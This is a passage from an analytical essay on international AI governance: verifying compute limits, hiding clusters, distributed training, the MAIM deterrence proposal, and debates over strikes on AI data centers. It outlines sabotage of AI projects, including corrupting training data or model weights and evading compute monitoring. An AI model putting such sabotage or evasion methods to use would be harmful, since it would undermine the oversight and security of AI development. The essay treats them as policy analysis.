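At declared sites, inspectors would have to distinguish permitted work, such as running an existing chatbot, from forbidden training. They could use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun samples of the operator's declared work. If they still could not tell, the operator would have to switch the chips off. Monitoring devices inside the chips might eventually replace some inspectors, but Scher and colleagues expect reliable devices to take two to five years to develop.

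Enforcing limits on computing power looks achievable. The Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes, even under pessimistic technical and political assumptions, that states could verify rules on AI in data centers within a few years, given serious effort. Enforcement gets harder as models improve, because a sufficiently capable AI could do dangerous research without any new training. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models were not obviously capable enough for this to matter much. That assumption is less safe after more than a year of further progress.

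Inspections also expose secrets. An article in War on the Rocks draws on work by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare partly because the access needed to prove compliance also reveals things a rival could exploit. The draft agreement would give inspectors less access to sensitive military sites and rely more on automated checks there. That might persuade armed forces to accept it, but it would weaken inspection in some of the places where cheating would be easiest.

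### How large a hidden cluster could be

A register covers only the chips that inspectors know about. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding undeclared clusters is the part of enforcement most likely to fail as the necessary clusters get smaller.

Satellites appear to be reliable for detecting data centers above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100 chips. This figure is based on one analysis, in which a program searching satellite images found every data center above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. Large sites have cooling equipment that few other buildings need. At 1,000 chips, the equipment resembles that of a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container.

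The table combines their findings with figures from the draft agreement. It assumes that the chips run at half their maximum speed and that nobody tries to disguise the site.

| Cluster size in H100s | Time to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Draft's target for registering it | Visible from outside? |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Day 1 | Yes |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 | Usually |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Rarely |
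| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | No |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | No |

The targets are ambitious and don't entirely fit the rest of the draft. Members have 120 days to find clusters, but under the draft's own timetable, finding them could take up to two years.

Deliberate concealment makes enforcement harder. Koopmanschap and Barten think a government would find it difficult to hide 100,000 chips, but they cannot rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000. Public information can link about 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Those chips are probably scattered among many owners, so a million is only an upper bound on the size of a secret cluster.

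Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, find that a state could hide a large computing cluster under the sea only at great cost and with long delays, mainly because big training runs need constant repairs by hand. They think a state would be more likely to use underground or disguised buildings on land. Electricity records would expose some of these, but a state might secretly generate its own power.

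Governments would therefore also need spies and informants. A large project employs builders, electricians, technicians and researchers, any of whom might talk. The draft would forbid retaliation against people who report violations, cancel any contract that required their silence, and offer them and their families asylum. Informants would probably help most with large projects, because fewer people know about small ones.

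### From a suspicion to the use of force

A member that suspects a site could ask for a challenge inspection. The host country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours of the Council's decision, but no country would have to accept more than twenty such inspections a year. Because the Council would act by consensus, the United States and China could each block an inspection on its own territory.

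A member could also file a formal complaint. The accused government would have 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain itself. If the Council then found a violation, it could order closer monitoring, demand that the country give up its chips, call for sanctions or recommend force. Findings also require consensus, so either of the two founding members could block one against itself.

Even if the Council acted without delay, a complaint followed by an inspection would take about six days. Under the draft's assumptions, 100,000 H100s would need about 12 days to reach 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, a hundred times the legal limit. Sanctions could hardly take effect in the remaining six days, so the host government would have to cut the power or other states would have to consider force. Smaller clusters are harder to find, but they leave more time for peaceful pressure, since 1,000 chips would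 need more than three years to do the same work.

The draft's article on force, much like the one in the book's treaty, would let a single member act alone. Members would also promise not to retaliate for a justified strike or treat it as aggression. That promise might restrain a small country if all its allies had made it too. It would be a weak safeguard in a crisis between the United States and China, because one could veto every peaceful step and the other could still attack without a vote.

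Scher and colleagues mention, though not in their draft agreement, that American and Chinese officials could install switches in each other's clusters that would permanently disable the chips if one side broke the agreement. Both governments would have to accept that a rival could shut down much of their AI industry, but they would have an alternative to bombing a nuclear power.

Countries outside the agreement would have no right to AI chips from its members, who could also cut off their access to rented computing power. MIRI argues that this control over chips, factories and cloud services could make the agreement effective before every country joined. A country that left would have to surrender or disable its large clusters during its one-year notice period.

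### Smuggling and training across many sites

The register would be incomplete from the start. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and one million H100s into China. Many of those chips may be in ordinary commercial use, and a Chinese government that had joined the agreement could find a good number of them. But if it wanted to build a secret cluster, smuggled chips would be a convenient source, because the manufacturers' records would not identify the final owner.

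Delay would also give inspectors more chips to find. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year.

A developer might also avoid building a large cluster by dividing training among many small sites connected over the internet. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, models this and finds that developers could exceed the draft's limit, and those in European and Californian law, without any site above 16 H100s. Spreading out the work wastes computing power, and the waste grows with scale. The hardware would cost less than $2 million at the draft's limit but nearly $4 billion at California's.

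The results are least certain at the top of that range, because they extrapolate from experiments much smaller than the runs they describe. The low figure is the bigger problem for the draft, because it means a fairly small company could break the rule. Rahman, who also works at MIRI, thinks governments could restore control by combining chip registers, informants, surprise inspections and a limit on each site's memory as well as its speed.

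The draft now includes such a memory limit. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* argues that a large operation would then need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one, making the operation much harder to keep secret. That argument is persuasive for now, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if training across many sites keeps improving, within a decade outsiders could lose the ability to detect the largest training runs.

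### How better algorithms shrink the target

Better algorithms could defeat enforcement even if nobody smuggled a chip. Each improvement lets a developer reach the same capability with less computation, and so with a smaller cluster. If a project needs *N*<sub>0</sub> chips today and algorithms become *g* times more efficient each year, then after *t* years it will need

*N* = *N*<sub>0</sub> / *g*<sup>*t*</sup>

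chips for a training run of the same length.

Suppose that training a dangerous system would now take 100,000 H100s for 100 days. If efficiency triples every year, the same system will need about 33,000 chips next year, 11,000 the year after and 3,700 the year after that. The number falls below 10,000, where satellite detection starts to become unreliable, after about two years and one month. After eight years it is 16, few enough that the developer no longer has to register anything.

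Estimates of the actual rate of algorithmic progress vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts it at around threefold a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an analysis of 231 language models in which the computation needed for a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, a gain of about 2.7 times a year, with a plausible range of 4.5 to 14.3 months. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates 16 to 60 times a year by tracking the model that reached each level of capability with the least computation.

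The draft would restrict research on more efficient training and better AI chips to slow this progress. After corresponding with its authors, Rahman assumed that software would still become 1.5 times more efficient each year under the agreement. The table applies three of these rates to the example.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Years until 10,000 chips are enough | Years until 16 chips are enough |
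|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.5 times | 5.7 | 21.6 |
| 3 times | 2.1 | 8.0 |
| 16 times | 0.8 | 3.2 |

The restrictions on research matter at least as much as the limits on chips. Without them, the smallest clusters might become dangerous within eight years or fewer, rather than two decades. But research is harder to police than hardware. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to interview and keep track of, but a few researchers working privately on a new method would be much harder to notice. One important discovery could undo years of enforcement. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the necessary computation about sevenfold.

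Chips are also improving. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that the work they do per watt grows about 1.6-fold each year. Together with a threefold yearly gain from algorithms, that would cut the example's power use from 130 megawatts to less than 10 in about 20 months.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives some reason to expect a slower decline, because it finds that past gains depended heavily on scale. An earlier estimate put the total gain over a decade at 22,000 times, but for very small models it may have been only about 20 times. If small clusters benefit less from new methods, they will take longer to become dangerous than the table suggests. This is only slightly reassuring, because the models in that comparison used about a hundred million times less computation than the draft's main limit, and 16 H100s could train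 one in about a second.

### False alarms

A search sensitive enough to find small clusters will also flag many unrelated buildings. Smelters, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines draw large amounts of power day and night, as data centers do. Koopmanschap and Barten cite 137 mining sites in the United States, some drawing as much as 500 megawatts. A hidden cluster drawing 100 kilowatts, enough for about 100 H100s, would resemble millions of ordinary businesses.

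Suppose a country has one secret AI cluster and 1,000 legitimate sites with large, steady power use. If analysts correctly flag the cluster and wrongly flag 2% of the legitimate sites, they will have 21 flagged sites, 20 of them false alarms. The draft allows only twenty inspections a year, so inspectors could not check them all in that time.

In a country that cooperates, these mistakes do little harm, because anyone who walks into a large data center can see what it is. Inspectors in Iraq could not settle the argument over its weapons as quickly, because they had to search a whole country for things that were easy to move. The danger lies in countries that refuse to admit inspectors, because other governments would have to decide whether to bomb a building based on satellite images, power use and informants. A government can also have ordinary reasons for keeping foreigners out of a military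 site or a chemical plant.

Even a correctly identified AI cluster might not be dangerous. Like the book's treaty, the draft treats any unauthorized development over its limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so a company training an ordinary commercial model could become a military target.

### What governments have adopted

As of December 2026, no government has adopted the draft or any similar ban on large training runs. The laws that use compute thresholds mostly require developers to test their models or disclose information. The European Union's AI Act requires safety evaluations for general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. California's SB 53 requires developers of models above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP to publish safety information and report incidents, with fines of up to $1 million. From October 2023 to January 2025, an American executive order required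 companies to report training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

Governments have gone further in controlling the chips themselves, though mainly to gain an advantage over rivals. The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022 and tightened the rules in each of the next three years. In January 2025 the Biden administration announced caps on how much computing power most countries could import. According to Egan, the United States had withdrawn those caps by July. In May 2025 it also announced a partnership that would let the United Arab Emirates import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. One year's imports would be enough for several of the largest clusters in the table above.

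Scher and colleagues accept that governments do not yet want the proposed agreement, and outline a gradual route to it. The United States and China would begin with a joint declaration on responsible AI development and some chip tracking, then tell each other about major training runs in advance. They would negotiate a ban only after that.

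## Threats of sabotage between the United States and China, 2025 and 2026

A joint ban would require the American and Chinese governments to fear superintelligence more than they fear each other. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) doubt that the two governments will. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes deterrence that relies on the countries' rivalry. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI when the paper appeared in March 2025. They expect each country to sabotage any attempt by the other to dominate the world through AI, and think the threat of sabotage could make both hold back.

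Bostrom's coalition uses force on behalf of humanity, including the people of the state it attacks, whereas the United States and China each act mainly for themselves. Each fears that its rival might lose control of a superintelligence, which would endanger everyone, or might keep control and use it to subdue other countries. Only the loss of control resembles Bostrom's case. The threat of domination would remain even if engineers solved every safety problem, and it might get worse, since an AI that reliably obeys its owners is a better tool for ruling other people. A government that feared domination could therefore bomb a project that had no chance of causing extinction.

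Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the winner of an AI race might set up an "unshakable totalitarian regime". Bostrom would count a repressive world government, like extinction, as an existential disaster. But each side is likely to see that danger only in the other's victory, so the argument gives both a reason to attack.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, in which a state that launches a nuclear attack first expects its enemy to retaliate and destroy it. Under MAIM, a state that gets too close to superintelligence expects its rivals to wreck the project before it succeeds, through preventive force or sabotage short of force.

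They list actions of increasing severity, which they call an escalation ladder. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI.

| Step | What a state might do |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Read developers' workplace messages or hack their phones |
| Covert sabotage | Use insiders or hackers to corrupt training data or model weights, or make chips fail more often |
| Overt cyberattack | Delete code, or disable a data center's cooling or power supply |
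| Physical attack | Strike a data center or the power plant that serves it |
| Broader hostilities | Attack many data centers, or threaten targets unrelated to AI |

The covert steps are attractive because training runs are unpredictable even without interference, so a company whose new model disappoints may blame bad luck or its own engineers. Hendrycks and colleagues compare such sabotage to Stuxnet, the malicious software that secretly damaged Iran's nuclear enrichment equipment. They think strikes on data centers are probably unnecessary but include them as an option.

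They also argue that a government could not easily protect its project. Nobody can currently defend an above-ground data center from hypersonic missiles. Building one deep underground would take three to five times as long and could push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Spies and hackers could still get in, and a rival could sabotage the site during the years of construction.

The paper's boldest claim is that MAIM "already describes the strategic picture AI superpowers find themselves in". The United States and China could plausibly each do serious damage to the other's AI industry, but it is much less clear whether this deters either of them. Evidence is hard to find because outsiders may never hear of successful covert sabotage, and successful deterrence leaves no attacks to count. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), a reply to critics by Hendrycks and his colleague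 Adam Khoja, contains some evidence against deterrence. It says that most leading AI companies are planning for an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research with no human involvement. MAIM is supposed to discourage this activity above all, so the threat had evidently not discouraged the companies as of September 2025.

### Conditions for a stable standoff

Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect the standoff to stay peaceful on its own. They point out that the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty in 1972 to limit missile defenses, because a country that felt safe from retaliation might be tempted to strike first. They likewise want the AI powers to agree not to bury or fortify their largest data centers, since even a rumor of fortification could alarm a rival.

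Each side should make clear which actions it might take and in what order, so that the other does not mistake a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. Governments should build large data centers far from cities and improve their cyberweapons so that they need missiles less. They should stop smugglers from supplying chips to terrorists or reckless governments, which might ignore the threat of sabotage.

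The paper's last set of measures would help rivals tell a dangerous project from an ordinary chatbot service. States could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. AI systems might eventually do the inspecting, examining code on site and reporting only whether the operator was breaking the rules, which would protect commercial and military secrets. The two sides could also build a joint off-switch. MAIM would then look much like the verified agreements that MIRI wants, except that threats would bring the parties to negotiate. Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary pause because armed forces want the capabilities it would forbid, and because a treaty that nobody can check or enforce would fail. This objection is weaker against MIRI's draft, which includes inspections and military action.

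Some of the measures conflict. Weak computer security makes a laboratory easier to sabotage without missiles, but it also makes the model weights easier to steal. A thief could spread the dangerous technology to a second country, and then neither government could end the danger by attacking the other's data centers.

### Why a declining power might attack

*Rationalist Explanations for War*, a 1995 article by James Fearon, sets out political scientists' standard explanation of why a state might start a war to stop a rival from growing stronger. War is destructive, so two states should usually be able to find a peaceful division of whatever they are disputing that leaves both better off. But a rising state may promise to be generous later, and nothing will make it keep that promise once it has the power to take more. Its rival may therefore prefer to fight while it still has a good chance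 of winning. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

Robert Powell gave a general condition for it in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006). Let *B* be the value of everything the two states can share if they never fight. Let *M*<sub>R</sub> and *M*<sub>D</sub> be the least that the rising and declining states can secure for themselves now, by fighting if necessary, let *M*′<sub>R</sub> be the least that the rising state can secure next year, and let *δ* be the present value of one unit received a year from now. Peace breaks down if

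*δM*′<sub>R</sub> − *M*<sub>R</sub> > *B* − (*M*<sub>R</sub> + *M*<sub>D</sub>).

The left side is how much the rising state's bargaining position improves if its rival waits, and the right side is what the two states together would lose by fighting. If the left side is larger, no peaceful offer that the rising state would still honor next year is good enough for its rival.

Suppose the two states share benefits worth 1 each year, forever, and value each year's benefits at 90% of the previous year's, so the total is worth 10. A war would destroy a fifth of this and give the rest to the winner. If the states are evenly matched today, each can expect 4 from a war, and avoiding it saves 2. If waiting a year would raise the rising state's chance of winning to 90%, it could then expect 7.2 from a war, which is worth 6.48 today. This gain of 2.48 exceeds the 2 that peace saves, so the declining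 state attacks now and expects 4. By waiting, it would get at most 3.52, even if it received all of this year's benefits and all later benefits except the 7.2 its rival could expect from a war. If the rising state's chance of winning would grow to only 70%, its gain is 1.04, and peace is possible.

A war between nuclear powers can be so destructive that attacking a rising rival is the worse choice. Suppose a war would destroy 90% of the total, leaving each side with an expected 0.5. Even if the rising state could seize everything next year, its rival would do better to take this year's benefits, worth 1, than to fight. This would not hold if leaders thought foreign domination was worse than destruction. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red", and fear that officials might accept a large risk of losing control of AI for the same reason.

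Sabotage causes much smaller losses than war. If a cyberattack caused the two sides combined losses of 0.2 and permanently stopped the shift in power, it would be worthwhile once the rising state stood to control more than about 57% of the total next year. The model therefore supports the prediction that rivals will try the lower steps of the escalation ladder, but it gives much less reason to expect missile strikes. The result depends heavily on the assumption that the cyberattack stops the shift permanently. An attack that only delayed the shift would be worth less, and each repeat would cause new losses.

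In Powell's model the rising state is dangerous only because it will be strong, but a superintelligence project might also destroy both states. In the example where the rising state's chance of winning grows to 70%, the shift in power alone would not make the declining state attack, because it could get up to 4.96 by waiting and only 4 from war. If the project also had more than about a 24% chance of killing everyone before next year, the declining state would prefer war.

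The danger also gives the rising state a reason to stop. At that level of risk, it could expect only about 3.8 from continuing if it had to concede this year's benefits to keep the peace. It could expect 5 if both states gave up such projects and shared the benefits equally. An agreement to stop would then leave both better off than either war or a race, provided each could check that the other was complying. But the two governments would also have to roughly agree on the risk. A government that put the chance of disaster at 1% would see a demand to stop as an attempt to hold it back.

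### Whether rivals can see enough

MAIM requires governments to know when a rival is getting close to superintelligence. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that they will. Governments can count chips and data centers, but a new algorithm may matter more and leaves little physical evidence. His example is DeepSeek's R1 model, which surprised senior American officials in January 2025. More than a dozen American laboratories work on advanced AI, many at several sites, and a breakthrough at any of them might come too fast for foreign intelligence agencies to understand it.

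Arnold considers two mistakes that American analysts might make. They might see China buying large numbers of chips for a national cloud computing service, mistake this for a superintelligence project and recommend sabotage. Or they might miss a new design that gave China a decisive lead. If officials think the second mistake would be fatal to their country, they will accept many mistakes of the first kind. Each government also knows that the other is thinking this way, so it has more reason to attack first. This resembles the spiral of fear that Shue describes in his case for a rule against striking first.

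Espionage can make the spiral worse, because a spy who learns how close a rival is to superintelligence may also learn how to build it. Governments might also hide their progress with false information.

Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor information and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but they argue that any race to superintelligence has these problems, with or without MAIM, and that their proposed inspections and regular talks would reduce them. The point about inspections is fair, but a government that has prepared cyberattacks and declared itself willing to use them can act on a false alarm faster than one that has not. The proposals reduce the danger only if inspections begin before the threats become routine, and threats take much less time to organize.

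According to *Superintelligence Strategy*, a state can expect sabotage if any rival finds its project unacceptably risky. The most alarmed government therefore sets the limit on acceptable risk for everyone, as in the unilateralist's curse. People who think every superintelligence project is too dangerous might welcome this, but it is harder to welcome if that government might fire missiles because of faulty intelligence.

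### Red lines

A nuclear attack is easy to recognize, whereas an AI project becomes dangerous gradually. Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, points out that the United States could add chips and lengthen training runs a little at a time, so that China never saw an obvious moment to act. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, reviews the arguments on both sides, including the replies to earlier criticism he wrote with Peter Wildeford. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.)

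Hendrycks and Khoja propose the intelligence recursion as a workable red line. They say disruption would clearly be justified if a huge number of AI systems in a rival country were designing the next generation with no human involvement. David Abecassis, who worked on MIRI's draft agreement, objected that a recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too quickly for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that it would take months to years according to most projections, and that inspections would let states set earlier limits if those projections proved too optimistic.

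They also argue that deterrence doesn't need exact limits. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival seems eager to test the threshold. Delaney makes a similar point about Russian aircraft near NATO countries. Russia doesn't know exactly what would lead those countries to shoot one down, but it would probably take more risks if it knew they never would.

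These comparisons show that vague threats can work when the forbidden act, such as taking down a power grid with a cyberattack, is far from anything a country normally does. But AI companies improve their models and automate more of their research every month, so under a vague limit they would have little idea when to stop. Human involvement in research can also shrink gradually, and a company could keep a few people nominally in charge.

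### Whether sabotage deters or only delays

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, of the research organization RAND, argued that even a believable threat of sabotage might not deter anyone. They reasoned that a state would lose its project whether it abandoned the project or its rivals destroyed it, so it would be no worse off if it kept racing, and it might succeed.

This can be put in numbers. Let *W* be the value of winning the race, *m* the chance that rivals wreck the project, and *K* the extra harm a state suffers from an attack, beyond losing the project. Racing is worthwhile as long as

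(1 − *m*) × *W* > *m* × *K*.

If *K*, the extra harm of being stopped by force rather than stopping voluntarily, is zero, the state should race whenever it has any chance of success. If rivals have a 90% chance of stopping it, racing is no longer worthwhile once the extra harm is more than one ninth of the value of the prize. Some extra harm is likely. A country that stops voluntarily can use its data centers for other purposes, while one whose data centers are bombed has to replace them, and overt attacks would frighten investors. But these losses might not deter a government that values the prize as highly as world domination.

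Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a state determined to race. Threats would push the state toward less dangerous methods, and defending its laboratories would take money and time. If it kept fortifying them and refused to negotiate, they argue, others would have ample proof of its hostile intentions. They are right about the cost, but the proof is doubtful, because a government threatened with sabotage would want to protect its laboratories even if it had no plan to dominate anybody.

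They also argue that under MAIM, the risk of sabotage can deter a state even if it wouldn't know who attacked it. This is true only if the victim notices the sabotage. If hackers degrade a model so quietly that its developers blame their own code, the developers will fix what they can and train it again, so the sabotage can delay the project but not deter them from continuing.

The length of the delay is also uncertain. Hendrycks and Khoja say that powerful states could block the supply of AI hardware for months or years. Delaney counts an attack as successful if it sets American development back by at least six months. He notes that work might continue in underground data centers or across many small sites, but replies that chips are still concentrated in a few places and that a country which suspected hidden flaws in its own models might be afraid to use them in its armed forces. If each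 attack bought six months and had a 3% chance of starting a major war, holding back a determined rival for five years would take ten attacks and carry a 26% chance of major war. The risk would be much lower if a few early attacks persuaded the rival to negotiate.

### The risk of escalation

Delaney breaks the prediction behind MAIM into three claims and estimates how likely each is, given the ones before it.

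- **China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence: about 70%.** Even a superintelligence might find it hard to disable every Chinese nuclear weapon, and some influential people in China doubt that today's methods will lead to superintelligence.
- **China then delays American development by at least six months through sabotage or force: about 60%.** It would not trust American promises, but it might fear retaliation or expect to catch up by stealing the technology.
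- **The United States backs down rather than risk a world war: about 60%.** Most Americans would prefer a negotiated settlement to a nuclear war, but leaders might think giving in looked weak, or assume that China was bluffing.

Multiplying these probabilities gives about a 25% chance that MAIM will work as its supporters predict. The figures are one researcher's judgment, but multiplying them is useful because MAIM fails if any one of the claims is false. The most dangerous outcome is that China attacks and the United States does not back down. Delaney's figures put the probability of this at 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4, or about 17%, which is not much lower than the chance of success. Such a confrontation would not necessarily lead to a large war, since the first attacks would probably be digital and the two governments could still negotiate.

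Delaney's list of what China might do goes further than the escalation ladder in *Superintelligence Strategy*. It includes hiring criminals to damage power connections, assassinating leading researchers, and exploding nuclear weapons high above the United States to destroy electronics across much of the country. He thinks the more extreme options are much less likely. He also notes that the United States could be the attacker and China the target, or that Russia could take China's place. Russia has less hope of competing in AI, so it would have less to lose by attacking other countries' projects.

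The RAND critics called threats of sabotage unilateral and coercive, and worried that states would act too early on bad intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this confuses self-defense with aggression. In their view, a state that seeks total dominance through superintelligence is the coercive one, and its bid "can be considered an act of war". Bostrom made a similar argument in 2002, when he called reckless development an act of aggression because it endangered everyone. Hendrycks and Khoja's version is harder to defend because it also covers a state that is merely about to become too powerful. Older writers on just war were wary of attacks meant only to preserve a balance of power, since nearly any growing country could become a target. The law doesn't recognize the claim either. Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to change as officials come to understand the technology. That may happen,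 but rivals would have to agree on the new norm before it could make sabotage less likely to start a war.

Their broader reply is that escalation is coming anyway. A country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might even choose preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models. MAIM would give such a country less drastic options and more time to talk. This is the best argument for the proposal, but it depends on comparing a race with open threats of sabotage to a race without them, which nobody can yet do with confidence.

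Delaney shows how much the choice depends on other beliefs. Someone who thinks a rushed superintelligence would almost certainly escape control should want China to be able to slow the United States down, even at some risk of war, and should therefore oppose better security for American data centers. Someone who thinks the safety problem is manageable and nuclear war is the larger danger should want those data centers protected and Chinese leaders reassured. Both views support more research on verification.

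Mueller, one of the RAND critics, has since helped develop an alternative. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that countries make themselves resilient enough to get through a rival's breakthrough. In Powell's model, resilience shrinks the shift in power and so reduces the reason to attack. Resilience would do little against a superintelligence that nobody controlled.

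### The 2026 proposal to plan for strikes on China

Most of this debate imagined China attacking American projects. In August 2026 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI*, which also considered American attacks on Chinese projects. Its author, Jacob Stokes, is deputy director of the center's Indo-Pacific program and worked on national security in the Obama administration. The report is mainly about how the United States or China might gain or lose influence as AGI develops, and military strikes are one part of it.

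The United States was ahead at the time, by a few months according to Epoch AI's estimate. Stokes thought China might still make a surprise breakthrough, for example in robotics. According to Huaqiao Net (2026), a Chinese-language news site, he listed diplomatic, espionage, cyber and military responses, including strikes on the data centers that train and run a Chinese AGI and preventive strikes before China had one. At an online event on 3 September, he said the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and others should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such actions.

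Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes the former official, Stokes, on how a state that had fallen behind could sabotage the leader's systems. It could send in agents or launch a cyberattack, which Stokes thought "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". He also observed that "data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions", but warned that bombing would cross a major threshold in relations between the United States and China. The French technology site Developpez.com, in *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, quotes him as calling strikes the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war.

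Stokes was therefore asking the government to prepare an option he acknowledged was dangerous, not recommending that it bomb China. The Star's headline, *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026), describes this fairly. Governments plan for many wars they hope to avoid, and a plan made calmly may be better than one made in a panic. But the proposal differs from Bostrom's argument because its trigger is that China might reach AGI before the United States, and an AGI that matched human abilities would not necessarily threaten anyone's survival. If the same system would be acceptable under American control, the aim of the strike is to preserve American power.

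AGI is also a poor trigger even by the standards of deterrence's supporters. A year earlier, Hendrycks and Khoja had cited it as an example of a threshold too vague to influence a rival, because nobody agrees on when a system has reached it. Intelligence would also be a problem. According to Huaqiao Net, Stokes himself said that for decades American agencies had not been organized to spy for technological secrets. A preventive strike would come when the evidence was weakest, but if the United States waited for better evidence, China might by then have the system and perhaps copies of it elsewhere.

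American critics focused on the risk of war. William Hartung, an arms analyst at a Washington nonprofit, said that a strike could start a war between two nuclear powers, with tragic results for everyone. He thought that attacking data centers over how China might or might not use them in future would be extremely reckless. Wilkins mocked the proposal and complained that it treats AGI as inevitable when scientists still disagree about whether it is possible. Hartung's objection is much stronger, because a government can sensibly plan for something that is only possible, but this plan could do enormous harm if it went wrong.

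Chinese commentators objected more to the choice of target. The news site Guancha (2026) reported criticism that the report used a technology that did not yet exist to justify attacking civilian infrastructure, pushing technological competition toward war. Peng Jiahao, a researcher at an AI institute in Shanghai, saw the proposal as a sign that the United States was getting desperate, according to the headline in Kankan News (2026). Huaqiao Net's article acknowledged that a think tank does not make American policy, but said that openly discussing such strikes would still damage relations.

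Hu Xijin, the former editor of the state-run newspaper *Global Times*, made the most extreme threat. According to Taiwan's SETN (2026), he warned that if the United States attacked Chinese data centers, China would retaliate beyond the Asia-Pacific region and fire missiles at the American mainland. Hu does not speak for the Chinese government, and a commentator does not have to carry out his threats. But *Superintelligence Strategy* places a strike on a data center one step below broader hostilities on its escalation ladder, and assumes that both sides could recognize the difference and stop there. Hu threatened to go straight to broader hostilities, and if Chinese leaders agree with him, a strike meant to disable one AI project would begin a war between nuclear powers.

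## What strikes on nuclear sites and data centers have achieved

Hu's threat concerns what a strike on a data center might start, but a government considering one would also need to know how long the strike would delay the project. No state has openly bombed another's AI project to stop it, so the evidence has to come from attacks on nuclear programs since 1942 and on commercial data centers in 2026.

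### Sixteen attacks on nuclear programs

*Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012) summarizes the main statistical research on what attacks on nuclear facilities have achieved. Fuhrmann and Kreps, both political scientists, began the research in 2007, after Israel bombed a reactor in Syria. They listed every attack on a nuclear facility since 1941 and every known case in which a government seriously considered an attack but did not carry it out.

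Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, found that a state is more likely to attack another's nuclear program if the two have fought before. Another team later reran the original data and code and got the same estimate for this effect, which confirms the calculation but not the interpretation. Fuhrmann and Kreps also found that governments are more likely to consider attacking an authoritarian state's program than a democracy's. Neither the prospect of retaliation nor international condemnation seems to deter attackers, who will accept severe consequences if they feel threatened enough.

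Some individual cases suggest that the threat of retaliation may deter attackers mainly when the target is strong, a pattern that an average over all countries could hide. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* describes how India's prime minister Indira Gandhi approved a strike on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta, then called it off at the last minute. Indian officials feared, among other things, international condemnation. The United States considered bombing China's program in the early 1960s and North Korea's in 1994, and held back partly because the military costs looked too high. In 1969 the Soviet Union considered striking China, which by then had the bomb, but did not. The only attack Fuhrmann lists on a nuclear site in a country that already had nuclear weapons is Iraq's firing of Scud missiles at Israel's Dimona plant in 1991, none of which landed close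 to it.

*Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2011) examined 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007 that were meant to delay a country's first nuclear bomb. Peacetime attacks delayed the target's program only modestly. Wartime attacks did worse, because bombs missed or the attackers did not know where the important sites were. In the 1991 Gulf War, for example, some Iraqi plants survived because American planners did not know they existed.

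Israel carried out the only two peacetime attacks, on Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and each target had one main facility. Two cases are weak support for any general rule, especially since states presumably attack where they expect to succeed.

Kreps and Fuhrmann also noted that the attacks that worked came long before any nuclear threat was imminent, when international law least permits force and other governments are most likely to object. This complicates Bostrom's argument, which permits force only after all persuasion has failed, because by then the program may have grown too large and scattered to bomb effectively.

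### Osirak, 1981

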